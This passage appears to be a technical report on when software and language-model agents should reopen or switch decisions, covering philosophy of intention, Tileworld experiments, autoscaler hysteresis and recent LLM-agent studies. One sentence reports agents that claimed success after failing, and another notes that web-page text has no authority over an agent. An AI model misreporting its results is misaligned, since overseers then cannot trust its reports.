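Now suppose a failing disk would destroy customer orders worth 1,000 units. The condition for leaving becomes 1,000p − 3(1 − p) > 1, so the agent should leave A when p is above 0.4% and return only when it is below 0.2%. If p starts at 50%, the agent needs evidence that is about 500 times as likely with a healthy disk as with a failing one before it should return.

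Unequal margins can also let an agent leave one option quickly while making few unnecessary moves. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 1, suppose the agent uses a margin of 0 for moving to B, the safer server, and 3 for returning to A. If B becomes better by 1, the agent leaves A after 1.2 checks on average. If the servers are equally good, it moves only about 0.4 times a day, compared with about three times a day when the margin is 2 in both directions. The disadvantage is that if A becomes better by 1, the agent takes 44 checks, or more than seven hours, to return.

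The larger margin should apply to leaving A if the move is irreversible, for example because it wipes A's disk. Waiting keeps both options open, so the agent should require stronger evidence before it moves. But if A's disk may be failing, waiting could also destroy the data. The agent should then first copy the data somewhere safe, so that a mistake in either moving or waiting is easier to undo.

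## When should an agent reopen a decision it has made?

An agent should reopen a decision when the likely benefit of rethinking it outweighs the time and effort it takes. The agent usually can't know the benefit until it has rethought the decision, so it needs a quick rule or habit that is right often enough. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a habit rational, and computer scientists have tested several of these rules in simulations.

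An agent can reopen a decision without changing it. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* gives the example of someone who has booked a train and a hotel to see a musical in New York. Then a favourite artist announces a concert closer to home. Reopening the decision means weighing the concert against the musical, and the person may well keep the trip. If they don't, they must also revise the rest of the plan, such as by cancelling the hotel. The website's agent might likewise reconsider at 14:30 whether to stay on server A, and decide to stay. A reversal rate doesn't count that reconsideration, although it took time.

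### Why decide anything in advance?

The best-known argument for leaving decisions closed comes from the philosophy of action. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future instead of waiting to decide until it is time to act.

1. Thinking takes time, and there may be too little of it at the moment of action. Deciding early lets an agent think when it has the time.
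2. People need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Bratman's wife can plan to meet a Sunday flight only if Bratman has settled on taking it.
3. Plans help with both by narrowing later thinking. The intention to fly raises the question of how to get to the airport. A plan to see a friend that afternoon rules out the afternoon limousine, which leaves only a taxi and a bus to compare.
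4. A plan that is always open to question can't narrow anything, and nobody can rely on it.

So intentions should resist reconsideration by default. Bratman accepts that, as a result, it can be reasonable to carry out a plan you would reasonably have dropped if you had stopped to think about it.

The first premise matters less when thinking takes little time or computation. An agent that only has to compare two response times can repeat the comparison every ten minutes without much loss. The second premise still applies, because other agents may be relying on the agent's choice.

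### What reopening costs

You don't always need to reconsider a decision when you learn something new. Bratman says you have to reconsider a plan if you learn that you can't carry it out, but you can ignore another reason in its favour. The difficult cases lie in between, such as when you arrive at the theatre and find that the tickets cost more than you expected, or hear on the way about a string quartet playing the same evening.

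In such cases Bratman asks whether reconsidering would change the decision and, if so, whether the change would be worth the trouble. Suppose the website's agent has spent six hours converting a database and has five hours left. It learns of a tool that could do the whole job in three hours, but it would first have to spend 1 hour 45 minutes undoing its work so far. Comparing the two methods properly would take half an hour.

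Carrying on takes 5 hours. Spending half an hour comparing the methods, then undoing the work and using the new tool, takes 5 hours 15 minutes in total, so the agent is better off leaving the decision closed. But if it has already made the comparison, switching takes only another 4 hours 45 minutes, and the agent should switch. Reconsidering would therefore change the decision here, but still not be worth the time.

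The six hours already spent are a sunk cost, so they appear in neither total. Someone who counts them would carry on even if undoing the work took five minutes. The opposite mistake is to treat the time needed to undo the work as sunk too, and compare five hours with three. That time hasn't been spent yet, so it belongs in the total for changing.

### Habits and rule-worship

An agent seldom has these figures before it reconsiders, and calculating them each time would use up the time it hoped to save. Bratman points out that people mostly rely on habits, such as noticing some problems and ignoring others, instead of deliberating about whether to deliberate. Such a habit is reasonable if its expected long-term results are good enough, and following it in a particular case is then reasonable too.

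Those results include the effect on other people. If I know you rarely reconsider a lunch appointment, I will be more willing to make one with you. Someone starting to write a book can also justify early sacrifices more easily if they know they won't treat every setback as an excuse to stop.

An agent that leaves a decision closed out of habit, when it can see that reopening it would be better, seems to make the mistake that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "superstitious rule-worship." Smart was objecting to rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their results. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has good results, but breaking one promise, made to a dying person on a desert island, would do more good. Smart thought it would be rule-worship to keep the promise anyway.

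Bratman replies that the habits apply only when it isn't obvious whether to reconsider. In his view, an agent that finds reconsidering obviously worthwhile must do it, unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgment. Many language models have such a reason, because they give objections too much weight. What looks obvious to such a model just after an objection is a poor reason to reopen a decision.

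The philosopher Edward McClennen thinks a rational agent should sometimes stick to a plan even when dropping it is obviously better. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make you ill for a while but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, before you have to drink. By the afternoon you have no reason to drink the toxin, and because you can foresee this at midnight, you can't form the intention. McClennen argues that a policy of following through is rational because an agent who had one could form the intention and get the money. Michael Bratman disagrees, because by the afternoon the agent is only choosing between being ill and being well.

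However, Bratman suspects that McClennen's approach may suit the design of artificial agents. A designer can choose whichever strategy works best in the long run and build it in, so nobody has to justify a rule by its results while ignoring the results of breaking it. This distinction between artificial agents and people was reasonable in 1992, but language-model agents make it less clear. A model can read its own rule in the prompt, work out what the rule is for and notice when following it doesn't serve that purpose, much as a person would.

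### Can a decision create its own reason?

Deciding to do something can't create a reason to do it if there was none before. Otherwise an agent could justify any choice just by making it. Bratman largely agrees, and holds that an intention isn't a reason in the way that a desire and a belief together are. It gives only a "framework reason", which shapes what the agent considers next and gets its force from the usefulness of planning as a whole. If servers A and B are equally good, choosing A gives the agent a reason to move on to something else, but it doesn't make A any better.

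Tenenbaum argues in *Minimalism about Intention* that intentions for the future impose no rational requirements of their own. On this view, any requirement that seems to come from an intention comes from the agent's judgments about what is good or from what it is already doing.

His example is a December holiday. You judge that several destinations would be equally good, settle on Paris, and a few days later buy a ticket that you can't return. Before you settle, there is no intention. After you buy the ticket, your actions and judgments explain why you should go. So an intention could have force of its own only in the few days between. Tenenbaum considers four rules that might apply then:

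- Be disposed not to reconsider the intention.
- Don't abandon it without reconsidering.
- Don't abandon it just because you have reconsidered.
- If you intend an end, intend the means.

Each allows for special circumstances. He argues that only the first is defensible and that its best support comes from the practical limits of agents like us, though he has doubts about that support too.

He makes a similar point about beliefs. Someone with good evidence for a claim shouldn't start believing the opposite without new information, because the evidence still supports the claim, and having believed it yesterday gives them no further reason to keep believing it. The same explanation applies to the website's agent when a chance reading sends it to server B, since that choice would be just as wrong if the agent had never chosen before.

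Some people would say it is irrational to change your mind for no reason, because others can exploit it. Suppose an agent pays $1 each time it moves visitors between two equally good servers, A and B, and its preference flips at every check. If the visitors start on A, then after 100 moves the agent has paid $100 and they are back on A, even though each move gave the agent what it wanted at the time. Philosophers call this a money pump.

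The money pump shows that repeatedly paying to end up where you started is a bad policy, but it proves much less about ordinary changes of mind. If a backup slows A for ten minutes, an agent that moves to B and back also pays $2 and ends where it began, but its visitors have a faster site in the meantime. A single groundless change costs only one fee, so it can't drain an agent's money. An agent that can predict its next switch can also refuse the first trade, because it knows its dollar buys only ten minutes on B.

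An agent can lose all its money through repeated trades without changing its mind. If it always prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, it will keep paying a fee to swap each option for the next. The money pump argument therefore doesn't support a separate duty to stick to decisions. The loss comes from the fees, which a sensible agent would take into account even without such a duty.

In later lectures, Bratman (2016) still gives practical reasons for being a planning agent but argues that they need supplementing. He concedes that it isn't clear why plans should have any special stability.

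### When the acting self disagrees

Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks why an agent's earlier judgment should outrank the one it would make now, if it no longer thinks the plan is good when the time comes to act. It can't be enough that the earlier self wanted to control the later one. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, which worked whether or not he agreed with it at the time, but someone who forms an intention expects to follow it freely and to find that reasonable.

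Temptation is the usual reason to trust an earlier judgment over a current one. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that temptation often works by changing what people think is best. A smoker who gives in has often come to believe, for the moment, that one cigarette is fine, so they can't rely on their current judgment to resist.

Holton's solution is a resolution, which consists of two intentions. The smoker intends not to smoke and not to let anything deflect that intention. If the smoker never reopens the question, the judgment has no chance to shift. Keeping the question closed takes willpower, which Holton treats as a skill that people can strengthen with practice or exhaust through overuse.

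Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that a second intention, meant to protect the first, is no safer than the first. Her two main premises are that temptation makes it seem to people that they have a reason to do the tempting thing, and that if they seem to have a reason to reach some end, they seem to have an equally strong reason to take the only sensible means to it. To smoke without acting against their own intentions, smokers have to drop the intention not to smoke, so they seem to have a reason to drop it. By the same reasoning, they seem to have an equally strong reason to drop the intention that protects it. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire, which she argues can block a temptation that an intention can't.

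Her argument shows that both intentions come under the same pressure. It doesn't quite show that both must give way, since people with willpower might resist it. But Holton then needs to explain why willpower protects the second intention better than it would have protected the first.

An instruction to a language model has a similar weakness. If the prompt says "keep the visitors on A until 15:00" and also "don't reconsider this", someone who sends a persuasive message at 14:50 can argue against both instructions at once. A program that blocks the move would still work, but it is an external constraint, like tying Ulysses to the mast.

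Hinchman criticizes Holton over the toxin puzzle, in which you are paid for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not you then drink it. Holton thinks that if such offers were common, it would be rational to train yourself not to reconsider, and you could then form the intention to drink. Hinchman replies that you would still expect to feel like an idiot afterwards for making yourself ill when you already had the money. You might be happy with the deal as a whole and still be unable to make sense of trusting the intention.

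Bratman uses expected regret to distinguish the two kinds of case. A dieter expects to be glad later of having refused dessert, while the toxin drinker expects to be sorry for having drunk the toxin. Hinchman accepts the idea but gives a counterexample to Bratman's version, which relies on your attitude once it will no longer change. If you are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents, you can still sensibly intend to spend a loving week with them first, even though you know you will regret it for the rest of your life. Hinchman concludes that an intention resembles a story told to a later self who can appreciate it, and that this self needn't be the one you will actually become.

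The story-telling theory is hard to test, and it may describe people better than machines. The question about regret is more useful. To decide whether to keep a plan under pressure, the website's agent can consider how the choice will look at the end of the day, when all the readings are in the log.

### Bold and cautious agents

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned Bratman's theory into a design for software agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Their agent filters out options that conflict with its plans, so that it doesn't spend time on them. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets a conflicting option through if it looks important enough. The agent then weighs the option against its plan and may still keep the plan. They call the agent cautious when it lets a conflicting option through and bold when it doesn't.

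Their example is Rosie, a robot sent to fix a computer display by replacing its picture tube.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, which is slightly better | Reconsiders, repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Reconsiders, replaces it as planned | No, nothing changed |
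| A spare tube, worse than the one she brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and quick to compare | Carries on | No, she missed a gain |
| A spare tube, slightly better but slow to compare | Carries on | Yes, she had more important work |

A designer can't remove all the bad outcomes, because reconsidering less often will make Rosie waste less time but miss more improvements, and reconsidering more often will do the opposite.

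Researchers tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes with tiles. Holes appear and disappear while the agent works, so a plan can become pointless or a better target can turn up. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version to compare cautious agents, which reconsidered at every time step, with bold agents, which finished each plan first, and with some in between. According to Cariani, the bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reopening decisions. When it changed very fast, the cautious agents did best.

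Pollack repeated and extended the experiment in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, a paper in NASA's archive. The original Tileworld gave an agent little to think about, so the new version had fuel to manage, stockpiles to build, and extra points for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, running each combination 51 times for 80,000 ticks.

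The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every speed. The gap was moderate, and it was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest speeds. As the world sped up, the gap grew and then shrank. Pollack's explanation is that a slow world offers few distractions and plenty of time to consider them, so ignoring them helps little. As the world speeds up, time spent thinking does more harm, but so does missing a good opportunity. At the fastest speed, both agents failed at nearly everything. Beyond a certain point, raising or lowering an agent's commitment also stopped affecting its score.

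Pollack therefore confirmed that commitment can help, but didn't find the advantage that Kinny and Georgeff had found for cautious agents in fast-changing worlds. The two experiments measured different things, since Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered on a schedule, whereas Pollack's filtered options and could let important ones through. Even Pollack's most committed agent sometimes reconsidered, so it may have caught the changes that mattered. Caution may also have had no advantage in Pollack's worlds, however fast they changed.

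Tileworld tests only part of Bratman's argument. Its agent works alone, so no one else relies on its plans, and commitment can help only by reducing how much the agent has to think. Commitment could be more useful in a shared environment.

### Knowing when to think again

Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999), in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, call an agent optimal if it deliberates whenever doing so will change its intentions, and never otherwise.

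They illustrate reconsideration with Milou, a simulated robot that has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B. Milou finds the main door to A closed, and the other route runs through a cluttered corridor, so it reconsiders and goes to B first. When it comes back, the door is still closed. Milou reconsiders again, but it has no alternative left and takes the corridor. By the definition, Milou was right to deliberate the first time but wasted effort by doing so again.

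An agent can't apply this definition directly, because it would have to deliberate to find out whether deliberation would change its mind. Bratman and colleagues add that if a quick test could identify exactly the worthwhile changes, the agent could make them and would have nothing left to deliberate about. The definition also ignores the time spent thinking. Under it, Rosie's decision to repair the old tube counts as correct, even though making that decision took more time than it was worth, and ignoring the spare that was slow to compare counts as a mistake.

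In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge have the agent estimate the result of deliberating, since it can't know the result in advance. The agent treats deliberation as one more action, whose value is its expected benefit minus the value of the time it takes. It deliberates when this is higher than the value of the next step of its plan. Suppose carrying on has a value of zero, deliberation takes time worth 2 units, and a change of plan gains 30 units on average. If deliberation leads to a change one time in ten, it is worth 3 − 2 = 1 unit, so the agent should deliberate. If it leads to a change only one time in twenty, it is worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 units, so the agent should carry on.

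Schut and Wooldridge tested this agent in Tileworld, where it outperformed agents with a fixed degree of caution. But it needed advance information about how its world tended to change, which they admit is a demanding assumption.

Cariani proposes something simpler. An early Tileworld agent reopened its decision when a new hole was worth more points than its target by a set amount, which is cheap but works only in Tileworld. Comparing how desirable the two options are overall would work anywhere, but that is nearly the whole job of deliberation. Cariani therefore compares them on single factors that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. The agent reopens the decision if, for at least one such factor *i*,

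dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

where dᵢ scores an option on that factor and τᵢ is the threshold for it. In Tileworld the factors could be a hole's points and how near it is.

For the website's agent, the obvious factor is response time. With a threshold of 40 milliseconds, the rule handles the earlier histories fairly well:

| What happens | B's lead over A | Does the agent reopen the decision? |
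|---|---|---|
| Chance reading (112 against 104) | 8 ms | No |
| Backup on A (240 against 110) | 130 ms | Yes, at once |
| Failing disk on A (130, 150, then 170 against 110) | 20, 40, then 60 ms | Yes, at the third reading |

Random variation alone would push B's lead above 40 milliseconds about once a day. With a switching margin, the agent would then move its visitors to B. Under Cariani's rule, it would only reconsider, and if it read the rest of its log, it would see that A is normally faster and keep its visitors there. Because a false alarm leads only to a little extra reasoning and drops no connections, the threshold can be lower than a switching margin would have to be.

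Under this rule, the agent takes longer to send visitors back to A after the backup ends. A is then only 10 milliseconds faster on average, which is below the threshold, so the agent switches back only when a chance reading exaggerates A's lead enough to pass it. This takes about two hours on average. The agent would switch back sooner if "no backup running" were one of its factors.

The rule works less well in other cases. Suppose B costs $5 a day less than A, the threshold for cost is $3, and the agent has already decided that A's speed is worth the extra money. Under the rule as Cariani states it, the agent reopens that decision at every check, 144 times a day, because B is still cheaper. The agent could avoid this by recording which differences it has already considered and reacting only when one of them grows. Under the rule, the agent can also miss an option that is slightly better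 in several ways, because no single factor crosses its threshold.

It also misses problems that take a lot of work to detect. If only an hour-long test would reveal that A's disk is wearing out, nothing prompts the agent to reconsider until the readings get worse. Cariani accepts this, because an agent that investigated every hidden factor would lose the benefit of having settled the question. That is sensible when a mistake causes a delay of a few milliseconds, but if a mistake could destroy customer orders, the agent should schedule the test in advance rather than wait for a warning sign.

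## Do switching rules from control theory work for language-model agents?

Switching margins and waiting periods work well for a system that takes simple measurements and chooses from a known list of options. Language-model agents often violate the assumptions behind these rules. An agent may be following a plan that was wrong from the start, its judgment can depend on which option it already chose, and it can think up new options at any time. No published experiment seems to have given a language-model agent a switching margin or an average dwell time and counted both unwarranted reversals and entrenchment. Related experiments suggest that getting an agent to stick to a plan is easier than getting it to succeed.

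### An autoscaler

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of servers, is a good example of the rules working. It can run many identical copies of a program, and its autoscaler adds or removes copies as the workload changes. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, a page of the system's documentation, the autoscaler by default checks the load every 15 seconds and calculates

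copies needed = current copies × (current load per copy / target load per copy)

rounded up to a whole number. Kubernetes (2025) gives the example of 50 copies with an average load of 90 when the target is 75. The autoscaler raises the number to 50 × 90/75 = 60.

Two default settings keep the number of copies steady. With one, the autoscaler does nothing if the load is within 10% of the target, which Kubernetes calls "a form of hysteresis". In the example, any number of copies from 55 to 66 would put the load in that range, so the number running depends partly on how many were running before.

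The other setting applies when the autoscaler is about to remove copies. It uses the highest number of copies it has calculated in the last five minutes, so if the load drops for four minutes and then returns, it removes nothing. It adds copies without this wait, which makes sense because a shortage slows the website for everyone, while a few spare copies only waste some computing power.

The autoscaler also avoids reacting twice to the same problem. Suppose it has just gone from 50 copies to 60, and the ten new ones are still starting up. The 50 old copies still show a load of 90, so the formula would give 60 × 90/75 = 72 copies. But before adding copies, the autoscaler counts any that aren't ready as having no load. That brings the average down to the target of 75, so it adds none. The website's agent needed a similar correction when it kept moving visitors based on old readings.

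### Where the assumptions fail

| What the rules assume | Autoscaler | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| A good option exists, and bad ones show up in the score | Too few copies means a high load | The plan may be wrong without the agent noticing |
| The score doesn't depend on the current option | The load is a measurement | The model tends to favour a choice it can see |
| Errors in the score are limited | The average covers many copies | One message can reverse the score |
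| The options are known | Whole numbers between two limits | The agent can invent new ones |
| Time runs on a clock | One check every 15 seconds | A step may take a second or an hour |

The dwell-time theorem assumes that each policy would reach the goal if the agent kept to it. If an agent has misdiagnosed a bug, a waiting period just keeps it working on the wrong repair for longer. A margin doesn't require every policy to work, because a wrong option's error score grows until the agent switches to a better one. But the score must reflect the agent's mistakes. Xu and colleagues' agents nearly always reported success even when they had failed, so a score based on their own reports would have given them no reason to switch.

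A model that can see its current choice already has a margin against switching, one that no developer set. Suppose a developer wants an agent to drop a plan when its confidence in it falls below 0.40. If seeing the plan raises the agent's confidence by 0.21, as seeing an earlier answer did for Gemma 3 12B, the agent will keep the plan until its confidence would be below 0.19 without that boost.

Separate thresholds for switching to a mode and switching back can stop small errors from causing oscillation. *Eureka* (2026), a design for systems of research agents, switches from a simple mode to a more elaborate one when the estimated benefit rises above a threshold a₊, and back when it falls below a lower threshold a₋. If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, the system switches to the elaborate mode only when the true benefit is above a₊ − ε, and back only when it is below a₋ + ε. If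 the thresholds are more than 2ε apart, no value of the true benefit meets both conditions, so the system can't switch back and forth unless the true benefit changes.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a margin can also guarantee a minimum time between switches, because a score needs time to cross the margin. If the score has to move 20 points and can't move faster than 5 points a minute, at least four minutes must pass.

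Language models don't reliably meet either condition. Under pressure, a model can switch to a wrong answer and become as confident in it as it was in the right one, and that change would exceed almost any margin in a single step.

A margin also guarantees less when an agent invents new options, because the formula for the average time between switches divides by the number of options. In the earlier example with a 50% margin, going from two options to twenty cuts the guaranteed average from about two hours to 12 minutes. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a book that presents this formula to designers of agents, warns that nothing establishes that the formula's assumptions hold for an agent.

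The theorems also measure dwell time on a clock, whereas developers often limit agents by counting steps. Ten steps may take ten seconds when an agent is reading files, or a day when it is waiting for test results. Developers should therefore measure the waiting period in a unit that tracks evidence of whether the policy is working, such as minutes for a server or completed tests for a bug repair.

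### Repair the plan or replace it?

An agent can also change part of a plan and keep the rest, which a rule for choosing between two options doesn't cover. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, calculates when each of the three responses in the title is best. In the model, repairing a plan takes more effort as the damage gets deeper. Making a new plan takes the same effort whatever the damage, but it changes more steps, which disrupts anyone relying on the old ones. An agent should therefore repair shallow damage, replan after deep damage, and abandon the goal if neither is worth the effort.

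A failure does more damage when later steps depend on earlier ones. In an 11-step plan where each step depends on the one before, a failure at a random step affects six steps on average, including the one that failed. If the steps are independent, it affects only the failed step. The same fault can therefore justify a repair in one plan and a fresh start in another.

Suppose a fresh plan would save two hours compared with a repaired one, but would change 24 steps instead of 4. The agent should keep the repaired plan if each changed step causes other people more than six minutes of extra work, because

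2 hours / (24 − 4) steps = 0.1 hours per step

If making a plan takes no effort and nobody else relies on the old one, Tewari's agent makes a new plan after every disturbance. As planning gets easier, coordination with others therefore becomes the only reason to keep a plan, and it is one of the two reasons Bratman gave. Tewari recommends a fixed penalty for each step an agent changes, so that agents don't constantly rewrite their plans.

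This conclusion assumes that a fresh plan is the best one available, but a language model's fresh plans vary from run to run, and some will be worse than the plan they replace. An agent therefore has another reason to keep a plan that is working, even if nobody else depends on it.

When disturbances keep coming and each revision takes effort, the best policy in Tewari's model is a form of hysteresis. The agent tolerates a slightly outdated plan, repairs it once the mismatch is large enough, and makes a new plan after enough repairs. Tewari tested these results on randomly generated cases of the model, not on real agents, but they fit the results of a travel-planning benchmark that Tewari cites. In that benchmark, repairs kept 86% to 92% of an itinerary, while replanning kept 57% to 65%. Full replanning succeeded more often only when the strongest model faced several disruptions at once.

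### How often should an agent make a new plan?

The experiments that come closest to testing a dwell time vary how often an agent plans. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B make a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. The model played a survival game and searched for a target in a network of points, with 100 runs each. It did best in both tasks when it planned at an intermediate frequency. In the search task, the agent that planned at every step was also the most likely to return to where it had been two steps earlier, which is a direct sign of oscillation.

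*PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite for an 8-billion-parameter model in BabyAI, a simulated world where agents follow instructions.

| New plan | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.2% | 15.8 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.6% | 18.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 53.3% | 24.5 |

The researchers had trained this model to update its plan at every step, so it may have been bad at following older plans. Paglieri and colleagues' model had no special training in planning. Whatever the cause, a waiting period that suits one agent can make another perform worse, so a developer would have to find the right length by experiment.

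An agent that replans only when evidence contradicts its current plan doesn't need to replan at fixed intervals. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner stopped to replan only when the partner's behaviour contradicted its beliefs about that partner. In one setting, it replanned twice per run on average and earned a reward of 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned 1,490. A third agent, which asked a language model whether to replan, replanned 119 times and earned 1,480. The rewards were similar, so most of the extra replanning was wasted.

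Prompting alone doesn't produce the same result. When Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan "only when necessary", the models often planned at every step or not at all. Training helped more. A trained 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher in the survival game than the untrained 70-billion-parameter one (0.387 against 0.379) and wrote 85% less text.

A new plan can also be better because the agent has learned more since it made the old one. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents explored a website and then planned again. The share of plan steps that perfectly matched human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed more of their subgoals with the new plans. So measuring how much a plan changes is a poor way to tell whether the change was a mistake.

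### Holding a plan until something goes wrong

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) comes closest to testing a waiting period that strong evidence can override. A small, fast model played the shooting game Doom, choosing a command every half second. When it was unsure or stuck, a slower reasoning model looked at the game and chose the command instead. In one version, the slower model's plans lasted only about a second. In three others, the agent kept each plan until the plan was finished or became impossible, the player suddenly lost health, or 45 seconds passed.

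| Version | Areas visited | Doors opened | Deaths per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short plans | 61 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Plans held (three versions) | 66 to 83 | 8.0 to 8.7 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Fixed command "explore", held in the same way | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

The player got further through the game when it held a plan, but it also got into more danger. No version finished the level. Each version played only three games, and the versions that held plans also received advice about the game, so we can't tell from the table how much holding a plan helped by itself. However, the player got as far with the fixed command as with the reasoning model's plans, which suggests that keeping to almost any plan helped more than choosing a good one.

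The reasoning model also shows how one wrong belief can spoil many plans. The advice included a note that some doors need keys. A closed door stopped a plan 25 times, and after 17 of those the model concluded that it needed a key, although the doors on its route were ordinary. The agent gave up each plan on time, as the rule required, but kept misunderstanding the problem. Its plans also relied on old information, because each took effect 9 to 29 seconds after the picture it was based on.

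In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026), ordinary software stored the agent's plan and made the agent consult it. In one puzzle game, agents abandoned the plan in 0% of the measured steps with the store and 100% without it. The gap overstates the effect, because the agents without the store never saw the plan. The software worked out what their plan would have been and counted every departure from it. The result does show that software can hold an agent to a plan, but this did not help the agents win, since none of them completed a level in 52 runs.

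Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried a simpler method. They gave Llama-3.1-70B 100 HotpotQA questions, ten times each, and told it at the third step to commit to one way of reasoning. The number of steps varied 28% less between runs than with irrelevant text of the same length. It varied 15% less than with the ordinary agent, but that difference could have been due to chance. Accuracy was slightly lower with the instruction (90.8%) than without it (92.3%). Mehta and Datta advise against general use of the instruction because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

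An agent that commits to a long plan has to rely on guesses about what it hasn't seen yet. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 puzzles in which an agent had to reach a coin without knowing how nine rooms were connected. Some agents planned only as far as they had seen, while others guessed the missing connections and planned the whole route.

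Both kinds of agent solved about the same share of puzzles, but the guessing agents made far more failed moves. They needed about 40% fewer calls to the model when they had accurate statistics about the layouts, but only slightly fewer otherwise. They also treated likely connections as almost certain, even when a connection held only 83% of the time. An agent that reads "A is usually faster" in its log might make the same mistake.

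### Summaries and precedents

Developers can also change what an agent reads about its past. Duan and colleagues found that when agents got stuck in loops, summarizing the record preserved strong models' accuracy better than making their actions more random. In the QCon San Francisco talk, Datadog's Dianhuan Lin recommends storing past decisions as precedents that an agent can look up in similar cases. People would first review the cases where the agent gives conflicting answers, since those show where a policy is unclear or a label is wrong.

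Precedents should reduce unwarranted reversals in close calls, but they could also make an agent keep decisions it should change. When the documentation was incomplete, valid experience helped Xu and colleagues' agents, but agents with outdated experience did worse than agents with none. A stored precedent should therefore include the facts it depended on, so the agent can check whether they still hold.

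### A procedure for the website's agent

These results suggest a procedure that relies as little as possible on a model's judgment of its own past choices. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. **Log the decision.** Record the time, the choice, who made it, the observations behind it and the conditions for reopening it.
2. **Check the conditions.** Have an ordinary program do this at every check. If none is met, keep the choice.
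3. **Get new evidence.** If a condition is met, measure again or ask the person concerned before deciding anything.
4. **Score the options blind.** Use a program if the comparison is only arithmetic. Otherwise have a model score the options under neutral names, without showing it which is current, and repeat this with the order reversed.
5. **Apply the margin.** Have a program switch only if the alternative's lead is larger than the margin and any waiting period is over.
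6. **Allow overrides.** Decisive evidence or a person's instruction to stop takes effect at once, regardless of the margin and the waiting period.

The log should contain mainly observations, because an old argument can mislead a model that rereads it. It should also be short, since in Sinha and colleagues' experiment the instructions to recheck everything eventually filled the models' context windows. The conditions for reopening a decision have to be easy to check. Cariani points out that otherwise the agent might as well decide again every time.

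Step 4 removes the boost that a model's current choice gets from being visible, but it also removes a source of stability. GPT-4o, for example, often changed answers that it couldn't see, even though nobody had disagreed. The margin in step 5 has to provide that stability instead. To estimate how large the margin should be, a developer can have the model score the same material several times, measure how much the scores vary, and add an allowance for the disruption of switching.

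Reversing the order of the options matters because some models tend to choose whichever comes first. When Bailo shuffled the options in a set of Doom questions, the accuracy of one small decision model, Strands Decider, fell from 59% to 38%, while the accuracy of others hardly changed.

An objection is different from an instruction to stop. If someone asks "Are you sure?", the agent should reopen the decision and go through steps 3 to 5, because models tend to give objections too much weight. If someone in charge of the website tells the agent to stop, it should stop first and discuss it afterwards. A similar sentence on a web page the agent is reading is neither, because its author has no authority over the agent.

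### Six checks

The procedure might work as follows for the two servers, using invented numbers. The agent reopens its decision if the other server's latest reading is more than 20 milliseconds faster, if the server it is using fails to answer, or if a person intervenes. A program then takes four new readings from each server and compares the averages. The margin is 20 milliseconds and the waiting period is 30 minutes.

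| Time | Reading on A | Reading on B | New averages | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 101 | 109 | Not needed | Choose A |
| 14:10 | 129 | 105 | A 102, B 109 | Reopen, keep A |
| 14:20 | 152 | 111 | A 149, B 110 | Reopen, move to B |
| 14:30 | 101 | 131 | A 102, B 129 | Reopen, stay on B |
| 14:40 | 99 | No answer | Not needed | Move to A at once |
| 14:50 | 102 | 112 | Not needed | Move to B at once |

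New measurements showed that A's slow reading at 14:10 was due to chance. At 14:20 the slowdown was real, so the agent moved the visitors to B. At 14:30, A was faster by 27 milliseconds, more than the margin, but the agent had to wait because it had moved them only ten minutes earlier. At 14:40, B stopped responding, which overrode the waiting period, so the agent moved them back to A. At 14:50, the administrator wrote, "Stop using A, I'm replacing its disk." B was working again, so the agent moved the visitors there, even though A was faster and the last move was only ten minutes old. The agent should also tell the administrator that B failed at 14:40.

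The waiting period did harm in this example because it kept the visitors on B just before B failed. A limit on the average rate of moves would have worked better. If the agent had been allowed three moves in quick succession and one more per hour after that, it would have left B at 14:30.

These error estimates assume that single readings vary by about 15 milliseconds, as before. While A is really 10 milliseconds faster, chance readings make an agent on A reopen its decision about 11 times a day. The new measurements nearly always show that A is still better, so the agent moves to B needlessly only about once every five or six weeks. If A slows to 150 milliseconds, the agent moves at the next check about four times in five. The rule's weakness is that the agent is slow to return to A after a backup ends. A's lead is then smaller than the margin, so going back takes about three hours on average,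 even without a waiting period.

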